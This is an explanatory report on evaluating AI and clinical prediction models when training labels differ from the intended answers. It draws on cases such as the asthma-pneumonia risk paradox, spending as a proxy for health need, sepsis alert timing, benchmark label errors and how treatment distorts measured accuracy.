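# Evaluating AI systems whose intended behaviour deliberately departs from their training labels

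## What a training label records and what a model is meant to do

Developers usually judge machine-learning models by comparing their output with recorded answers. For example, a hospital may have files on several thousand past patients that record whether each one survived. Developers train a model on most of the files, then count how often its output matches the recorded outcome in the rest. This works when the recorded answer is the one the developers want, but often it isn't. They may want a model that treats some patients differently than past doctors did, refers hard cases to a person, answers "I don't know", or declines a request, and the files may contain no examples of these behaviours. Medical researchers have worked on this problem since at least the mid-1990s, and developers of language models now face it too.

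In this report, a *label* is the answer, decision or outcome that someone recorded for a case and that developers use to train or score a model. The *intended answer* is what the model's designers want it to do in that case, according to a standard they have stated. Without a stated standard, a developer could pass off any error as deliberate. A *departure* is a case in which the model's output differs from the label, whether for good or bad reasons. The *agreement score* is the share of cases in which the output matches the label. Most papers call this accuracy, which is a suitable name only if the labels are right.

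### A thousand cases

If 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no labels match the intended answer, a model that always gives the intended answer scores 90% against the labels. A model that reproduces every label scores 100%, although it gives the intended answer in only 900 cases, so scoring against the labels ranks the worse model higher.

Another model could depart from the label in 100 cases where the label was correct and copy it everywhere else, including the 100 cases where the label was wrong. It would also score 90%, but it would be right in only 800 cases.

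| Model | Departures from the 900 correct labels | Departures from the 100 wrong labels | Agreement score | Cases right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always gives the intended answer | 0 | 100 | 90% | 1,000 |
| Copies every label | 0 | 0 | 100% | 900 |
| Departs only where the label was correct | 100 | 0 | 90% | 800 |

If 900 of 1,000 labels are correct, and a model departs from *c* of the correct labels and *w* of the wrong ones, it agrees with 1,000 − *c* − *w* labels and is right in 900 − *c* + *w* cases. A score of 90% agreement therefore means 100 departures, but the number of right answers could be anything from 800, if all the departures are from correct labels, to 1,000, if all are from wrong ones. The score measures how closely the model imitates whoever, or whatever, produced the labels.

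The same algebra suggests a remedy that requires less review. When two models face the same cases, the 900 is common to both and cancels out of the comparison, so a reviewer needs the intended answer only for cases in which a model departed from the label. Here, that is 100 cases for each model that matches 90% of the labels, instead of the full 1,000. The reviewer must get those answers from a source other than the labels. With more than two possible answers, the calculation is more complicated, because a model can depart from a wrong label and still give a wrong answer.

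The effect also occurs in ordinary benchmarks. In *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming* (2026), language models edit the weights of image classifiers, and some edits are meant to relabel a concept. The test set keeps the original labels, so when such an edit succeeds, the classifier's new answers for that concept count as errors. The score drops only slightly because the concept makes up a small part of the test set. The study reports the success of each edit separately from the change in accuracy.

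### Pneumonia and asthma

In the mid-1990s, researchers on a cost-effective health care project wanted to find pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) used the records of 14,199 adults from 78 American hospitals to train eight kinds of model on 9,847 patients and test them on the other 4,352. The label was whether the patient died in hospital within 60 days, and about 11% of the test patients did. Among the roughly 30% of patients that each model rated safest, fewer than 1.5% died. At every group size the researchers examined, the eight models' error rates were within one percentage point of each other.

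These results are good when measured against the records, but every patient in the database was an inpatient. The label therefore recorded death under hospital care, while the project's question was about death at home. Cooper and colleagues acknowledged this and stated their assumption that a patient with a very low probability of dying in hospital would also have a very low probability of dying if treated at home. They could not test this assumption with these records, and they judged that a trial randomly assigning patients to home or hospital would be unethical.

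*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a program that learned if-then rules from patient data, including a rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying. Caruana recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (American Association for the Advancement of Science) that the project's doctors thought the rule was probably a true pattern in the data. They explained that hospitals considered asthma so serious a risk that they usually admitted these patients at once, often straight to intensive care, and that the treatment worked well enough to bring their death rate below that of other patients. *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling* (Caruana, 2017) adds that people with asthma tend to seek care sooner. The models could not have told these two explanations apart,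 because the 46 findings they used do not include intensive care. Under either explanation, a model that sent asthma patients home because it rated them low-risk would take away the care that had lowered their risk.

Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project, but the team declined to use them on patients. It used logistic regression instead, which computes risk from a weighted sum of findings. That model had learned the asthma pattern too, but anyone could see the weight on asthma and change it. The team worried that the networks had also learned patterns nobody had noticed. For example, if pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy was protective.

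Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more flexible but still readable model on the same patients. It adds up a separate risk curve for each finding and for a few pairs of findings. The model learned the asthma pattern again, and also learned that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lower the risk of death. The researchers suspect these two patterns have the same cause as the asthma one. They propose deleting the asthma term or redrawing it by hand so that asthma raises the risk.

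Such a repair makes the model look worse on the old records, because the test patients came from the same hospitals and got the same care. The *Brier score* measures how much worse. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counting a death as 1 and survival as 0, so lower is better. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of asthma patients died under intensive treatment and that 20% would have died at home. A model that predicts 5% for each of them gets a Brier score of 0.0475 on these patients. A model that predicts 20%, which is the correct answer to the project's question, gets 0.070. If a share *p* of a group died and the model predicts *q* for everyone in it, the score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The last term is the squared difference between the risk under the care patients received and the risk the model predicts, so a model that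 correctly predicts the risk at home is penalised for the whole difference between the two risks.

Whether the unrepaired model is wrong depends on what it is used for. An insurer wants to know how many asthma patients will die under usual care, and the model's low risk estimate is accurate for that. Caruana (2022) says the original model is correct for actuarial use but needs repair before anyone uses it for treatment decisions. The intended answer differs between the two uses, even though the labels and the model are the same.

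Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023), in *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?*, go further and object to the repair itself. They argue that the model correctly estimated how likely a patient was to survive with usual inpatient care, but its users wanted to know how likely the patient was to survive if sent home. They fault the 2015 paper for patching whichever weights looked counterintuitive instead of pointing out that the model's underlying assumption had failed. This criticism seems right, because deleting the asthma term gives asthma patients the same risk as anyone else with their other findings, and nothing in the records shows how much higher their true risk at home should be. The patch also corrects only the patterns that strike a doctor as odd. Caruana and colleagues' practical defence is that ethics usually rules out collecting undistorted data, so hospitals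 must learn from the data they have. That is a fair reason to edit a model, but the edited model still doesn't estimate risk at home.

### Finer measures, same labels

Besides an agreement score, medical papers usually report two statistics that might seem more likely to expose the asthma problem. *Discrimination* is how well a model ranks cases that have the outcome above cases that do not. It is commonly measured by the AUROC, which is the probability that the model gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who lived. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Calibration* is how closely predicted probabilities match the frequency of outcomes, so that about 10 of every 100 patients given a 10% risk die. A model can do well on one and badly on the other. Halving every risk predicted by a well-calibrated model ruins its calibration but doesn't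 change the ranking, while giving every patient the average risk is well calibrated but doesn't rank patients at all. The Brier score is affected by both discrimination and calibration.

All of these take the label as the truth, so none of them can detect when a model has learned the labels accurately but the labels record the wrong thing. The readable pneumonia model had the best AUROC of the five methods that Caruana and colleagues compared (0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression), even though it had learned the asthma pattern. *Fixing a Model That Learned Worse Cancer Means Lower Risk* (2026) reports a recent example from bladder cancer. The data came from a prospective trial with examinations scheduled by protocol and were about as clean as such data gets, but the model still learned that worse disease meant a lower risk of recurrence. Checks of discrimination and calibration did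 not catch this, and neither did SHAP, a popular method for showing how much each input contributed to a prediction. The study recommends also comparing the direction of each effect with what clinicians specified beforehand, which works because that standard comes from outside the labels.

What the labels lack has a precise description. A *potential outcome* is what would happen to a given case under a given action, whether or not anyone took that action. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, write it as *Y*(*d*), the outcome under decision *d*. Each pneumonia patient has a *Y*(hospital) and a *Y*(home), and a record can show at most one of them. To estimate the other from records, an analyst has to assume several things, which Liu and colleagues set out:

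- The recorded outcome is the potential outcome for the action taken, and one person's treatment does not affect another person's outcome.
- Among people with the same recorded findings, who received which action was as good as random.
- Every kind of person had some chance of receiving each action, a condition called overlap.

The pneumonia database fails the overlap condition completely because nobody in it was treated at home, and adding more records of the same sort would not fix this.

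### Why labels and intended answers come apart

The asthma case is one of several ways in which a model can have good reason to depart from a label:

- The record is wrong, or it is a poor stand-in for what the designers care about. Liu and colleagues give the example of health systems that predict a patient's future costs as a proxy for medical need, because billing records contain costs.
- Treatment changed the outcome, as intensive care did for the asthma patients.
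- An earlier decision hid the outcome. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail until trial, nobody finds out whether that person would have come back to court. Researchers speak of *selective labels* when outcomes exist only for the cases that an earlier decision allowed them to observe.
- The right action was never among the labels. Files marked only "died" or "survived" contain no case marked "ask a specialist".

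Random label noise is a different and milder problem. Suppose a clerk miskeys 10% of yes-or-no labels, independently of the patient and of the model's errors. A model that is right in a share *a* of cases then has an expected agreement score of 0.9*a* + 0.1(1 − *a*), or 0.1 + 0.8*a*. The perfect model again scores 90%, while a model that is right in 800 cases of 1,000 scores about 74%. Random noise lowers the scores but, with enough cases, doesn't change how the models rank. The asthma labels, by contrast, err in one direction for one recognisable group, so a model can learn that pattern, and more data reinforces it.

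A change in the population is also a separate problem. Lasko and colleagues describe models that do well at the hospital where they were built and poorly at another, because the patients, diseases or recording practices differ. In these cases the label is still the intended answer, and the model is wrong about the new patients. Adding records from the new hospital to the training data tends to fix this for that hospital. New records would not fix the asthma problem, because any hospital that rushes asthma patients to intensive care would supply labels that confirm the pattern.

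### Keys of decisions and keys of outcomes

Labels can record either correct decisions or outcomes, and the two are easy to confuse. A decision key records what an informed judge would have done in each case, such as admitting the patient, while an outcome key records what happened afterwards. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, finds problems with both. Decision keys take a lot of work because someone has to ask experts about each case, and experts disagree, so the key depends on who is consulted. Outcome keys are often easier to obtain, but a good decision can have a bad outcome, and a bad decision a good one. A doctor can rightly admit a patient who then dies, or carelessly send home one who recovers. Scoring by outcomes therefore rewards luck and ignores what the decision-maker could have known at the time.

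Helzner's own solution is to test, without an answer key, whether an agent's choices are consistent in the way a stated theory of rational choice requires. This helps when no key exists, but a perfectly consistent agent can still choose an option that an expert would call wrong.

The pneumonia project shows how far a model's intended behaviour can depart from its training labels. In *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) ran the rule-learning program on the same patients, with death in hospital as the label. When both kinds of error counted equally, the program reached an accuracy of 0.899 by calling 98.9% of the test patients low-risk, including 422 of the 451 who died. Calling everyone low-risk would have scored 0.896. The clinicians, however, wanted 99% of the patients called low-risk to survive. To meet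 that target, the researchers weighted a missed death 30 times as heavily as a false alarm. The program then called 1,521 patients low-risk, of whom 15 died, and its accuracy fell to 0.446.

Almost all of the lost accuracy comes from 2,395 patients whom the program classified as high-risk and who lived. Each is an error by the outcome key, but many would not be errors by a decision key, since a doctor who admits a patient with a one-in-twenty chance of dying has made no mistake if that patient survives. Because their data covered only inpatients, the researchers named their two classes "low risk" and "high risk" and avoided "treat at home" and "admit", which would have implied a decision key they did not have.

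### Passing on, holding back and declining

A model can also depart from every possible label by not giving an answer of the expected kind. *Coverage* is the share of cases that the model decides or answers itself. If a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions and gets 760 right, its coverage is 80% and it is right in 95% of the cases it answers. If unanswered questions count as errors, its success rate is 76%. Neither rate means much without the coverage, since a model can reach a very high success rate by answering only the easiest questions.

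Three actions reduce coverage, and they call for different tests.

In *deferral*, the model passes a case to a named person or system that then decides it. For example, a pneumonia model might send every patient with asthma to the lung specialist on call. In *abstention*, the model gives no answer because it is not sure enough, and nobody else takes over. For example, a language model might reply that it does not know the year of an obscure treaty. In *refusal*, the model declines a request that it could carry out but should not, such as a request for working instructions for making a nerve agent.

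If a model defers on exactly the 100 wrongly labelled cases in the earlier example and matches the labels on the other 900, its agreement score is 90%, the same as that of the perfect model and the poor one. Whether deferring helps depends on the specialist. If the specialist repeats the recorded decisions, those 100 patients fare no better than under the model that copied every label. The value of an abstention depends on the answer the model would otherwise have given and how much harm a wrong answer would have done. In the nerve agent example, though, a correct answer would do the most harm.

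## When the record is wrong or measures the wrong thing

A developer who distrusts a label can sometimes get a better one. It may already be in the records, as when a hospital keeps diagnoses as well as bills, or an expert may be able to supply it by reviewing the case. Either is far easier than learning how a patient would have fared under different care. But the new label may have its own faults, and people who correct test labels can easily bias them in favour of the model they are testing.

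### Health spending and health need

Many American health systems use commercial software to choose patients for programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to people with complex illnesses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one such product at a large academic hospital, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The software used a year of insurance claims, but not the patient's race, to predict total medical spending in the following year. The hospital automatically put forward anyone whose predicted spending was above the 97th percentile for its programme.

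The software accurately predicted its label, which was spending. Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost about the same ($5,147 and $4,995 at the median score). But at the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of illnesses, which the researchers attribute to Black patients' poorer access to care and their dealings with the health system. An accurate forecast of spending therefore underestimates Black patients' need. In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill near the threshold. The Black share of selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

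They then trained new models on the same data with different labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% when the label was total spending and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The spending model's top 3% accounted for 16.5% of all spending and the chronic-conditions model's for 12.1%, so a developer who scored both on spending would have picked the model that was worse at finding sick patients.

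Doctors made the final enrolment decisions but corrected little of the bias. Of enrolled patients, 19.2% were Black, while 18.3% would have been if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with the same scores. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined predicted spending with predicted illness, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure.

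A count of illnesses is still a proxy for how much a patient would benefit from extra care. People who rarely see a doctor receive fewer diagnoses, and the sickest patients don't necessarily benefit most. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that health systems assume they do.

### Knee pain and the radiologist's grade

An expert's judgement can also be a stand-in for what we want to measure. Radiologists grade arthritis in knee X-rays on a scale developed decades ago in white British populations. Black patients in the United States report more pain than other patients with the same grade, which seemed to point to causes outside the knee, such as stress. In 2021, Emma Pierson and colleagues tested that explanation by training a neural network to predict the patient's own pain score from the X-ray, instead of the radiologist's grade. They used 25,049 X-rays from 2,877 patients for training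 and 11,320 X-rays from another 1,295 patients for testing.

On average, Black patients' pain scores were 10.6 points worse than other patients'. Adjusting for the radiologist's grade narrowed the gap by 9%, to 9.7 points, while adjusting for the network's prediction narrowed it by 43%, to 6.1. The X-rays evidently contained signs of pain that the grade leaves out. If the team had scored the network by how well it matched radiologists, its use of those signs would have counted as error.

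The network predicted pain better than the grade did even within racial groups, which suggests it was not just guessing the patient's race from the image and predicting pain from that. When trained on data with no Black patients, it closed 2.3 times as much of the gap as the grade did, compared with 4.9 times when trained on equally large but diverse sets. The network explained only 16% of the variation in pain (the grade explained 10%), and the researchers could not tell which features of the knee it used. They also could not test whether patients would do better if surgeons relied on it.

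### Sepsis alerts that come too late

A label can also be right about what happened but late. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. The Epic Sepsis Model, which many American hospitals use, gives each inpatient a new risk score every 20 minutes. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested it on 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 3,766 of them with sepsis. The label was whether and when the patient met official criteria for sepsis. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, doctors had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test by the time the patient met those criteria. An alert after such an order gives them little new information.

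| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the criteria were met | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any such order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model did no better than chance on the last measure, the only one that tests whether it can warn a doctor who does not yet suspect sepsis. Kamran and colleagues suspect that it partly picks up doctors' own suspicions, since its inputs include antibiotics. That can't be the whole explanation, because the performance of a simpler model that used no doctors' orders also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. It fell because less information is available early in a stay. The scoring method may also have contributed. Each stay was judged by its highest score, and patients with sepsis met the criteria after a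 median of 5 hours, whereas the others stayed for a median of 86 hours and so may have had more chances to reach a high score.

Moving the cut-off doesn't fix the label. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before the onset of sepsis under a standard definition. Even if a model predicted the recorded onset perfectly, most of them would already have wanted to treat by then.

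### Answer keys with mistakes in them

Other labels are mistakes. RVL-CDIP, the standard test of whether a model can sort scanned documents into types such as letters and invoices, has 400,000 labels. For *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) had people check all of them and found about 10.5% wrong. Yet the best published score is 98.8%. If the test portion has the same error rate as the rest, a model with that score must have reproduced nearly nine in ten of the wrong labels. It could do so because the mistakes follow patterns. For example, of the documents labelled as letters that the checkers moved to another category, 84% were memos. When Larson and Leach corrected the labels and fixed other defects, such as test documents that also appeared in the training data, the 13 models they retrained scored 0.9 to 2.9 points higher.

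Error rates elsewhere vary widely. *Jais 3* (2026) cites an estimate that 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a popular multiple-choice knowledge test, contain errors, and says that accounting for them can change how models rank in the worst-affected subjects. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) cites an audit of tests in which models translate questions into database queries. Corrections changed the ranking of methods there too. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), a person checked a sample of ImageNet-Hard, a collection of photographs that are difficult for image classifiers, and judged about 41% of the labels wrong. Difficult collections are likely to have high error rates, because a wrong label is one reason good models "fail" on an item.

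### Audit, then score

Language models now write long research reports containing hundreds of factual claims, and a specialist can need hours to check one of them. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD students to check claims from reports on their own specialities. The researchers hid claims with known answers among them. Most of these were real sentences into which the researchers had inserted an error. Working alone, the students judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly.

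The researchers then let models challenge the students' answers, using a protocol they call audit-then-score:

1. Experts give each claim a verdict and a reason. These form the first version of the key.
2. A model, the challenger, checks every claim. Wherever its verdict differs from the key, it submits the verdict with its evidence.
3. An auditor, who can be an expert or another model, compares the challenger's reasons with those in the key and accepts the new verdict only if its evidence is stronger.
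4. The accepted changes produce a new version of the key, and the challenger gets its score against that version.

When students acted as auditors against successively stronger challengers, accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 80.4%, 85.3% and then 90.9%. In the first of these rounds, the model corrected the student on 22.4% of the hidden claims and misled the student on 2.8%. People thus seem much better at judging a dispute than at checking a claim from scratch. However, the figures mainly measure how well people notice planted errors, because 120 of the 143 hidden claims in the final test set contain them. A checker who called every claim unsupported would score 84%.

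The resulting benchmark, DeepFact-Bench, has 944 claims from 20 reports. On its 621 test claims, the team's checking agent, DeepFact-Eval, scored 83.4%, compared with 69.1% for the best rival agent and 58.5% for the best conventional fact-checking system. Building the benchmark took more than 400 hours of expert time. On the test claims, about two-thirds of the effort went into the first set of verdicts, and the audits took less effort as fewer disputes remained.

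### Why checking only the disagreements inflates the score

In this protocol, the auditor sees only claims on which the model and the key disagree. Medical laboratories have long evaluated new tests in a similar way, called *discrepant analysis*, which *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2016) defines formally. If the new test and an imperfect older one agree, evaluators take the shared result as correct, and if they disagree, evaluators use a third test to decide.

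A review of only the cases where a model disagrees with the labels can raise the model's score but never lower it, because it doesn't check the apparent successes. Suppose a model agrees with 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no labels, but both are wrong in 50 of those 900 cases. A reviewer examines the 100 disagreements and correctly finds that the model was right in 60. The model's score rises from 90% to 96%, although its true accuracy is 91%.

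| Case | Number | Counted as right after the review | Actually right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model and label agree, both right | 850 | 850 | 850 |
| Model and label agree, both wrong | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| They disagree, model right | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| They disagree, label right | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 960 | 910 |

If the model and the label share a wrong answer in *b* of *n* cases, a flawless review of only their disagreements overstates the model's accuracy by exactly *b*/*n*. For example, if they share a wrong answer in 5% of cases, a model with a true accuracy of 91% gets a revised score of 96%. A better reviewer can't correct this, because the reviewer never sees those cases. Hadgu (1996), in *The discrepancy in discrepant analysis*, made the same objection to studies of DNA tests for chlamydia, arguing that their estimates are too high even when a perfect test settles the disagreements.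 If that test is imperfect, the estimates can be too high or too low, though *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* shows that the error usually favours the new test.

The RVL-CDIP test set includes 54 scans of a placeholder page stating that the image is not available online. The page fits none of the dataset's categories, but all 45 classifiers that Larson and Leach trained on the original labels classified every scan of it as an advertisement, and 43 of the scans were also labelled that way. A review of disagreements between the classifiers and the labels would have found the other 11 scans but counted the classifications of these 43 as correct.

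Laboratories still differ in how they handle discrepant results. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* investigated 62 of them and then reported that agreement on positive samples had improved to 95.3%, although 34 remained unresolved. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* also investigated its discrepancies but did not recalculate the test's performance. The second approach is safer because readers learn what went wrong without getting an inflated figure.

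AI researchers have run into the same problem. Huang and colleagues also tested DeepFact-Eval on 188 claims from SciFact, an older set of scientific claims. It disagreed with 29 of the labels, for a score of 84.6%. Their auditors decided that 12 of those 29 labels were not supported by the evidence supplied with them. Experts could settle 10 of the other 17 and sided with the model in 4. The researchers applied that 40% rate to all 17, counted the first 12 as successes for the model, and estimated its accuracy at 94.7%. However, a label with poor evidence may still be correct, and nobody checked the 159 labels the model agreed with.

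Reviewing only disagreements is enough for some purposes. In the worked example, the reviewer can correctly conclude that the model beats the labels by 20 cases, 60 against 40. The shortcut described earlier for comparing two models also works, unless reviewers correct the key only where one model disagreed with it and then score every model against the result. Suppose a second model is also right in 910 cases, including the 50 in which the first model and the label are both wrong. Against the revised key, the second model scores 86% and the first 96%, although they are equally accurate.

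DeepFact-Bench is open to this objection. Versions of DeepFact-Eval were used to challenge the answer key in the last two rounds, while most rival systems were never used this way. Huang and colleagues explain that they saw no reason for further revisions because no rival did better on the hidden claims. DeepFact-Eval may well be the best of these systems, but some of its 14-point lead could come from its role in revising the key.

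### Checking some of the agreements too

The remedy is to have reviewers also check a random sample of the cases in which the model and the label agree. They should judge each case without seeing either answer or knowing whether the two agreed. In the worked example, a random 200 of the 900 agreements would contain about 11 shared errors. That implies roughly 50 shared errors across all 900 and an estimated accuracy of 91%, with a margin of about 2.5 points either way. The reviewer would judge 300 cases instead of 100. Halving the margin would require checking about 480 of the 900 agreements.

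Small samples can rule out very little. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026), an audit of a cybersecurity benchmark, reports a blind check of 90 of the 1,400 tasks on which earlier rounds of review by language models had agreed. The reviewers changed two verdicts. They had deliberately sampled suspicious categories more heavily, so they weighted the result by category size, which gave an error rate of 0.85%, or about 12 tasks. In the category where the audit had found nothing wrong, they checked 40 tasks and found no errors. As a rule of thumb, when *m* random checks turn up no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/*m*, so the true rate in that category could still be as high as 7.5%.

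A random sample also shows whether a method for finding suspect labels works. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) flags items by the statistical pattern of models' answers. Of the flagged items, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the unflagged ones. That is a strong result, but the method could still miss most of the bad items if it flags only a small share of a benchmark. If it flagged 200 of 10,000 items, these rates would imply 162 bad items among the flagged and 294 among the rest.

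Blind review is slow, but reviewers who skip the blinding may be swayed by the machine's answer. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a clinician graded the importance of 24 facts from consultations without seeing the machine's grades, and differed from it on 15. After seeing the machine's grades and reasoning, the clinician changed 5 of those 15 to match. The study attributes the changes to relevant context that the clinician missed in the quick blind pass. That is plausible, but the study's design cannot distinguish better judgement from persuasion.

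Some cases have no single right answer. In *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026), a clinician re-examined 15 decisions about whether a patient qualified for a medical trial and called 10 of them ambiguous, accepting the recorded answer as one defensible reading. Reviewers need a way to mark such cases as ambiguous, or they will have to choose arbitrarily between the model's answer and the recorded one. Review also depends on there being a fact to establish. Experts' guesses about unobserved outcomes, or their preferences between research proposals, make a weaker answer key however carefully someone collects them.

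### Whether a model should help to revise its own key

Models are useful for finding mistakes because people can't feasibly check most benchmarks in full. Checking RVL-CDIP took seven student volunteers about two years. DeepFact's experts also did far better when a model gave them something to dispute.

But models make poor final judges of an answer key, because they tend to share errors with each other and with the labels they learned from. On ImageNet-A, another set of difficult photographs, the AI judges in *Hard or Mislabeled?* missed almost all the label errors that a person found. Correcting the key with their answers moved the best model's score by only 0.4 points and hardly changed the ranking, which could be mistaken for evidence that the key was sound. Models also differ in how readily they call a label wrong. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) used three models to re-check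 people's judgements of which of two chatbot answers was better. One model confirmed 191 errors, at least two of the three agreed on 118, and all three agreed on only 38. Even agreement between two models is weak evidence that they are right. In *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a second model confirmed all 40 of the verdicts it re-checked, but the paper warns that this does not rule out errors common to both.

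To guard against such drift, Huang and colleagues test each version of the key on the hidden claims and plan to bring experts back once revisions have changed more than 5% of the verdicts. The hidden claims are especially useful because they can expose errors that the model and the key share. In the first audit round, the student and the model were both wrong on 11.2% of those claims, and the audit corrected none of these errors.

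A model under test can therefore reasonably flag labels for review, as long as the people who settle the disputes don't know which answer is the model's. Its headline score should then come from cases chosen independently of the labels it flagged, such as a random sample that people have labelled blind. If that is too expensive, developers can publish scores against both the original and the revised labels, along with how many of the cases where the model agreed with the original label were checked.

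## When treatment changes the outcome that was predicted

If a doctor acts on a correct prediction and the treatment changes the outcome, the prediction can look like an error even though the label accurately records what happened to the patient. Reviewing the records more carefully does not help, because they contain no mistake.

Suppose a hospital model predicts which patients will deteriorate. It puts 100 patients at 40% risk and another 100 at 10%. Both figures are correct without extra treatment, so 40 untreated patients in the first group and 10 in the second deteriorate. When a model gives only two different predictions, its AUROC is the average of the share of deteriorating patients who were in the high-risk group (40 of 50, or 80%) and the share of the other patients who were in the low-risk group (90 of 150, or 60%). The AUROC here is 0.70. Then suppose doctors treat everyone in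 the high-risk group, which cuts their risk to 10%.

| | No one treated | High-risk group treated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High-risk patients who deteriorate | 40 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Low-risk patients who deteriorate | 10 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| AUROC | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Predicted risk divided by observed risk, high-risk group | 1 | 4 |

The treatment has kept 30 patients from deteriorating. The model's predictions have not changed, but it now appears to rank patients no better than chance and to overstate the risk fourfold in the high-risk group. Its Brier score still improves, from 0.165 to 0.135, because fewer patients deteriorate. If the treatment had cut the risk in the high-risk group to 5%, the AUROC would be 0.41, as if the model ranked patients backwards. The model is meant to predict each patient's risk without extra treatment, and the new labels no longer show what would have happened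 without it.

In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulate doctors acting on alerts from a published model that warns of deterioration on hospital wards. The simulation switched some alerted patients from untreated to treated, and changed some of their bad outcomes to good ones. As treatment became more frequent and more effective, the AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.24, although the predictions never changed. They warn that a hospital may abandon a working model if it takes such a fall as evidence that the model is failing. The team had already presented this simulation in a 2025 NEJM AI article, *Challenges in the Postmarket Surveillance of Clinical Prediction Models*.

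Machine-learning researchers call this *outcome performativity*. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) defines it as a situation in which the outcome depends causally on both the prediction and the features of the case.

### Victims of their own success

Lenert, Matheny and Walsh made this argument in 2019 in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…*. They wrote that the better a model and the treatment it prompts are at improving outcomes, the faster the model will appear to degrade. They warned that the usual response, refitting the model to recent records, may not be the best one. In the example above, a refitted model would put all 200 patients at 10%. If doctors trusted it, they would stop the extra treatment, and 40 patients in the first group would deteriorate again.

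They proposed modelling treatments along with the outcome and continuing to monitor the model's performance. In *Explicit causal reasoning is needed*, Sperrin, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) agreed about the problem but argued that modelling treatments directly was not enough. Doctors treat patients for reasons that also affect the outcome. Over a hospital stay, a patient's condition influences the treatment, which then changes the condition, and standard regression cannot separate these effects. Sperrin and colleagues argued that a model used for alerts should estimate "treatment-naïve" risk, the patient's risk if nobody intervenes.

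The reply is right that developers first have to decide what a predicted risk means. A 40% risk without treatment stays correct however many patients doctors treat, but a 40% risk under the care patients received goes out of date when that care changes. Estimating risk without treatment (treatment-naïve risk) is much harder than ordinary prediction, as Sperrin and colleagues acknowledge, and it depends on assumptions that developers can't confirm from the records.

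### Models that do harm and look better for it

A model can also change outcomes so that its predictions come true. van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, imagine a medical centre that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because the treatment has side effects. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and treats only the patients with the best predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the centre stops giving them radiotherapy. But radiotherapy was helping these patients, because fast-growing tumours respond better to it.

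An invented example shows what happens to the AUROC. The centre has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones, and it used to give them all radiotherapy. Sixty of the first group and 40 of the second survived six months, so the model predicts 60% survival for the first group and 40% for the second. The centre now treats only patients whose predicted survival is above 50%, so those with fast-growing tumours no longer get radiotherapy, and only 20 of them survive six months.

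| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Survivors, slow-growing tumours | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Survivors, fast-growing tumours | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| AUROC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients die, and the model appears to have improved.

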